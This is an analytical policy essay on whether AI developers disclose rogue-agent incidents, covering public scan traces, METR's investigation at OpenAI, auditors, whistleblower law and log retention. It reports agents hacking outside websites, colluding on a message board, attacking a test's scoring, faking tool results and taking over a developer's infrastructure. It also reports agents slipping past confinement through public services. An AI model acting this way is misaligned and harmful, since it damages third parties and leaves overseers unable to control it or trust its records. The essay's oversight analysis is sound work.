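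The board would also mostly investigate incidents that somebody had already revealed. It could help other companies learn from these incidents, and might uncover earlier warnings that a developer had kept quiet about. It would do little about an incident that nobody outside the developer had heard of. An agent's unwanted visa applications might fall outside its remit, because they weren't a cyber-attack.

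### Protection when exposure is unlikely

A company gets protection only if it reports, so withholding still costs it p(S + K) on average. If a protected report costs D, reporting is cheaper when

D < p(S + K),

The table uses the earlier invented case in which S and K are both 10.

| Chance of exposure (p) | Expected cost of withholding | Share of S that protection must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | More than 40% |
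| 10% | 2 | More than 80% |
| 5% | 1 | More than 90% |
| 1% | 0.2 | More than 98% |

Suppose half of S comes from lawsuits and regulators and half from customers and investors. Complete legal immunity would halve the loss from a public report, from 10 to 5. The company would then do better to report if p were above 25%, rather than 50%. This is useful, but the company would still do better not to report an incident with a 5% chance of exposure.

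Confidentiality helps more. Suppose a confidential report with immunity costs the company 1 in staff time, and it loses another 5 in business only if the incident becomes public anyway, which has probability p. Reporting then costs 1 + 5p on average, which is less than the 20p cost of not reporting if p is above about 7%. But customers and the public may never hear about the incident, so a confidential scheme should still require the company to tell the victim.

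If p is practically zero, a company loses nothing by staying silent, and even perfect protection can at best ensure that it loses nothing by reporting either. Protection could still persuade a company that wants to report but whose lawyers object. A company that cares only about its own losses would need a reward from the government, such as the "good faith" credits for near-misses. A credit worth 2 would outweigh the loss of 1 from reporting, even if nobody else could ever find out. But companies might then collect credits for trivial near-misses while staying silent about the serious ones, and officials who relied only on the companies' reports could not tell.

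## Outside detection, auditors and whistleblowers

Officials can check a company's reports only if they have evidence from another source. An agent may leave traces on public websites, the company may give outside investigators access, or its staff may disclose what they know. Each of these raises p, the chance that somebody reveals an incident the company has withheld.

### Traces on a public scanning service

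The website urlquery.net checks web pages for malicious code. Anyone can submit an address, and the service visits the page and usually publishes a record of the visit. An AI agent that can't open a page itself can have urlquery open it. On 23 September 2026, Transluce published an analysis of these records by Cable, Chiu and colleagues, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents.

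The earliest clear case dates from 6 March, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It tried a direct request, then a service that extracts the text of web pages. When both failed, it wrote a small program and put the code inside a web address. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same method. The latest activity was on 16 September, the day OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment.

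Three times, agents that couldn't get their data by ordinary means tried to hack the site that held it. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. The attempts were crude, and there is no sign that any succeeded. But the agents were apparently answering ordinary research questions, so a developer couldn't explain the attempts as a hacking test that accidentally reached outside sites.

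A week later the researchers published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which also used records from a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June agents had sent more than 200,000 requests through the archive to a US Department of Education site, including one simple hacking attempt. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

### How firmly the traces point to OpenAI

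Neither service records which developer an agent belongs to. The researchers mainly compared the traces with the activity on the German wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed came from its agents.

| Activity | Link to OpenAI | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute | Same targets, methods and timing as the wiki agents | Strong |
| Scans from mid-April to late June | Same data sources; collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity | Fairly strong |
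| US Department of Education | More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai" | Suggestive |
| University of New Mexico | No direct link to the wiki agents | Weaker |
| Library and Archives Canada | Similar methods | Not confidently attributed |
| Scans in November 2025 | Same data sources, simpler methods | Weak |

The shared stopping date is good evidence, because unrelated users would have had no reason to stop on the same date. The "oai" tag is less convincing by itself, since anyone can type it and the agents seem to have been answering a question from a public Google benchmark that any developer could use.

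After the prime minister announced the Australian breaches, OpenAI acknowledged its part in them on the day Transluce published its findings. Transluce thinks those breaches probably overlap with the attempt it found. The acknowledgement doesn't establish who was behind the other cases, including the September activity, which may have involved an attack on a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*.

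Public traces can also help show when a company knew about an incident. The wiki researchers' best guess, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, is that OpenAI employees found the posts and the agents' activity plummeted a day later. Transluce dates the end of that activity to 22 June. If both are right, OpenAI knew by about 21 June and took about 76 days to tell the public. The guess could be wrong, since activity also falls when a test ends.

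### What leaves no public trace

The records on urlquery exist because the agents were partly confined and had to go through public services that keep records. An agent with an unrestricted connection can go straight to its target and appear only in the target's private logs. Transluce's method therefore works best on partly confined agents and may miss those whose containment failed completely.

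It would also miss an agent that disables its developer's monitoring, copies model weights to a private server, sends emails, or rents a machine under a false name. Even on urlquery, some scans are private. The German wiki reliably saved only edits of more than 64 characters, so some deleted messages can't be recovered. Outsiders also can't see an agent's reasoning, which they would need to tell a deliberate attack from a clumsy search.

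Publishing the method may also make it less effective. Developers can now block their agents from urlquery, which closes one escape route, but an agent that finds another may leave its traces in places nobody checks.

Still, outsiders keep finding cases. On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported on a further set in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* later added attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency. None of those models were made by the four developers behind most known cases, although someone other than the developer may have been running them. In another October case, both the model and its operator are unknown.

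Outside finds could also help to estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations. Suppose its list has exactly 100 names, and outsiders independently find 20 affected organisations, 10 of which are on the list. OpenAI has then found half of the outsiders' cases. If its search worked equally well everywhere, the total would be

100 × 20 ÷ 10 = 200.

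Together, the two searches have found 110 incidents, so about 90 remain unknown. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. For rogue agents, the estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both sides to find. Doing the calculation also requires access to the company's confidential list, which an auditor could have.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders see some of its records after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked in its offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

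OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from the week beginning 7 July. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate about the models and their behaviour. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation.

METR added substantially to the public account. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing its answers. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but they show that even a developer's own records may not be reliable.

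The investigation provides much less information about whether OpenAI withheld anything. To judge that, the investigators would have needed to ask which managers saw the warnings of May and June and what those managers decided, but the investigation's terms excluded those questions.

OpenAI gave METR more access as the investigation went on. It had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the investigators grasped some of the most important ideas only on the last day, according to a *New York Times* report carried by The Indian Express. The investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Some copies of that model had taken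 part in the attack, and METR's chief scientist called its analysis "very credulous".

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text. The statement is useful because a reader would notice if it were missing or worded differently.

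METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Its dependence on companies for access was probably a bigger problem. METR admits it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI says in its defence that it invited the researchers, supported publication and set a precedent for the industry. This is partly fair, since no law required it to let anyone in. But Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

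The relationship continued after the critical findings. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House auditors

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer periods. On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists an independent external auditor among the accord's four layers of control.

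| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the outsiders may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI | METR, with free credits from OpenAI | Findings, after OpenAI removes non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Findings, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Only what Anthropic approves |
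| Faculty, owned by Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited rights than METR |
| Auditors under the Accord | Each company | Not specified | Not specified; they report to a board committee |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is clearly the best of these. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. But they can't read legally privileged material, which could matter a great deal after an incident, because if lawyers direct the investigation, some of the discussion about whether to tell a victim may be privileged.

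The companies didn't offer these terms at first. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to unnamed sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

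Faculty has a conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it, and its owner, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer with whom they do other significant business.

There is good evidence that auditor independence affects what auditors report. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of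 the effect came from the choice of auditor alone.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells such assessments. The auditor's job is to check whether controls and monitoring work, so a company could pass the audit without telling the victim of an incident, unless the audit also covers disclosure.

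### Legal protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that no auditor has thought to ask about. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing covered employees who report certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague responsible for handling such issues. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports, and large developers must provide a channel for anonymous internal reporting.

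The protection is narrow:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers who might notice one.
- The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An agent's break-in at a statistics portal may be neither.
- It doesn't cover talking to journalists or outside researchers.
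- It doesn't apply to staff at a company that only rents out servers.

The last restriction would be hard to overcome by protecting more people. A general California law protects employees who report that their employer is breaking the law, but a host that quietly closes a rogue agent's account usually hasn't broken any law.

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. It also says, in the statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers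 after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 may not help them, because it doesn't protect employees for disclosures to outside safety organisations. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may become more cautious, since they can see the dismissals but not the evidence behind them.

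A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials, Congress or their managers that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. Workers couldn't sign these rights away. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill, and like the other AI bills, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends.

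### Do awards and protection produce reports?

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. In the 2023 fiscal year it received over 18,000 tips and awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people, so most people who send a tip get nothing.

The number of tips doesn't show how many tipsters would have come forward without a reward. Better evidence comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), who studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a federal law often entitles them to a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may be easier for staff to recognise, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

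Employees also seem more willing to report problems when they have less to lose from retaliation. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees made more workplace-safety complaints when unemployment benefits rose, which reduced the financial harm of losing a job.

The SEC's whistleblower programme has the same gap as its disclosure rule for rogue AI activity. It pays for information about breaches of securities law, so a break-in counts only if the company has misled investors about it. Private companies can also mislead investors, but listed companies make many more statements to investors that might be false.

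### Shares, secrecy and loyalty

AI developers pay much of their staff's wages in shares, which gives employees a personal reason to avoid a scandal. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that among companies that misreported their accounts, those that gave ordinary employees more stock options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

Suppose an engineer would lose $3 million of shares if dismissed, and a tip to the SEC could bring a $4 million award. If reporting carries a 40% risk of dismissal, the engineer's expected loss is $1.2 million, and they need a 30% chance of the award to break even. If reporting anonymously cuts the risk to 5%, the expected loss is $150,000 and a chance of about 4% is enough. For this engineer, reliable anonymity is worth more than a much larger award. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, but if the testing team is small, the company may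 guess who sent one.

Confidentiality agreements can make underreporting worse. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to choose between keeping their vested shares and being free to criticise the company. One former employee reported giving up shares worth several times their family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the clause, said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, and released most former staff from it. SEC rules forbid listed and private companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop someone from contacting the agency, but ordinary secrecy clauses still make it risky to contact METR or a newspaper.

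Loyalty also discourages whistleblowing, since many safety researchers would rather fix a problem internally than embarrass a company they consider more careful than its rivals. Reporting concerns internally is often the best way to get an agent contained, but it doesn't increase p, the probability of outside detection, unless somebody eventually tells an outsider.

Insiders have talked despite having little legal protection. Unnamed people revealed Meta's incident within days of the company learning of it, and others told Reuters about the early warnings at OpenAI. These leaks have probably revealed more about the incidents of 2026 than any formal whistleblower channel, though formal reports may stay confidential. A company can't predict whether an incident will leak.

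### Will companies keep fewer records?

If auditors and whistleblowers can expose a company's records, the company may record less. It might keep transcripts for less time, or run risky tests with little logging. Outside detection would then raise p at first and lower it later.

Deleting transcripts, or never logging them, most threatens detection that relies on internal records. Deletion does not remove traces on urlquery or in a victim's logs, and it destroys evidence that might have cleared the developer. Developers also need transcripts to find out why a model failed, so logging nothing would slow their research, though deleting old transcripts would slow it much less.

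A legal minimum on how long companies keep records would address this directly, if it were long enough. OpenAI found the Medicare breach between 44 and 74 days after it happened, and Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days, so a company that deleted its records after 30 days might have found neither. Keeping records for six months would have covered both, but not most of the visa applications, which took about 13 months to find. Two years would have covered every known case.

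Existing duties fall well short of that. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends tamper-resistant logs but is voluntary. The EU's AI Act will require at least six months of logs for high-risk systems once those rules apply, but this doesn't cover a developer's internal tests. US law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't begun, but it doesn't require a company to create those records.

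Financial regulators can penalise firms for missing records without proving what was in them. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms a total of $1.1 billion, largely because they hadn't preserved work messages that employees sent on personal phones. A similar rule would let regulators penalise an AI developer for deleting its transcripts, even if nobody could prove that an incident had occurred.

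Auditors would also need a way to notice altered or missing logs. A developer could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone edits them. Fingerprints don't reveal runs that the developer never logged, but an auditor could look for those by comparing the logs with the processor time its host billed. If the developer paid for 1,000 hours of testing and has transcripts for 900, it should have to explain the other 100.

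Long transcripts are expensive to store, and some contain customers' data, which should be kept for as short a time as possible. A fingerprint can't show that an entry was true when the system made it, and METR found that agents had already learned to fake some of their entries. A retention rule doesn't ensure that anyone reads the logs, so auditors should read a random sample of runs, including runs in which the company says nothing happened.
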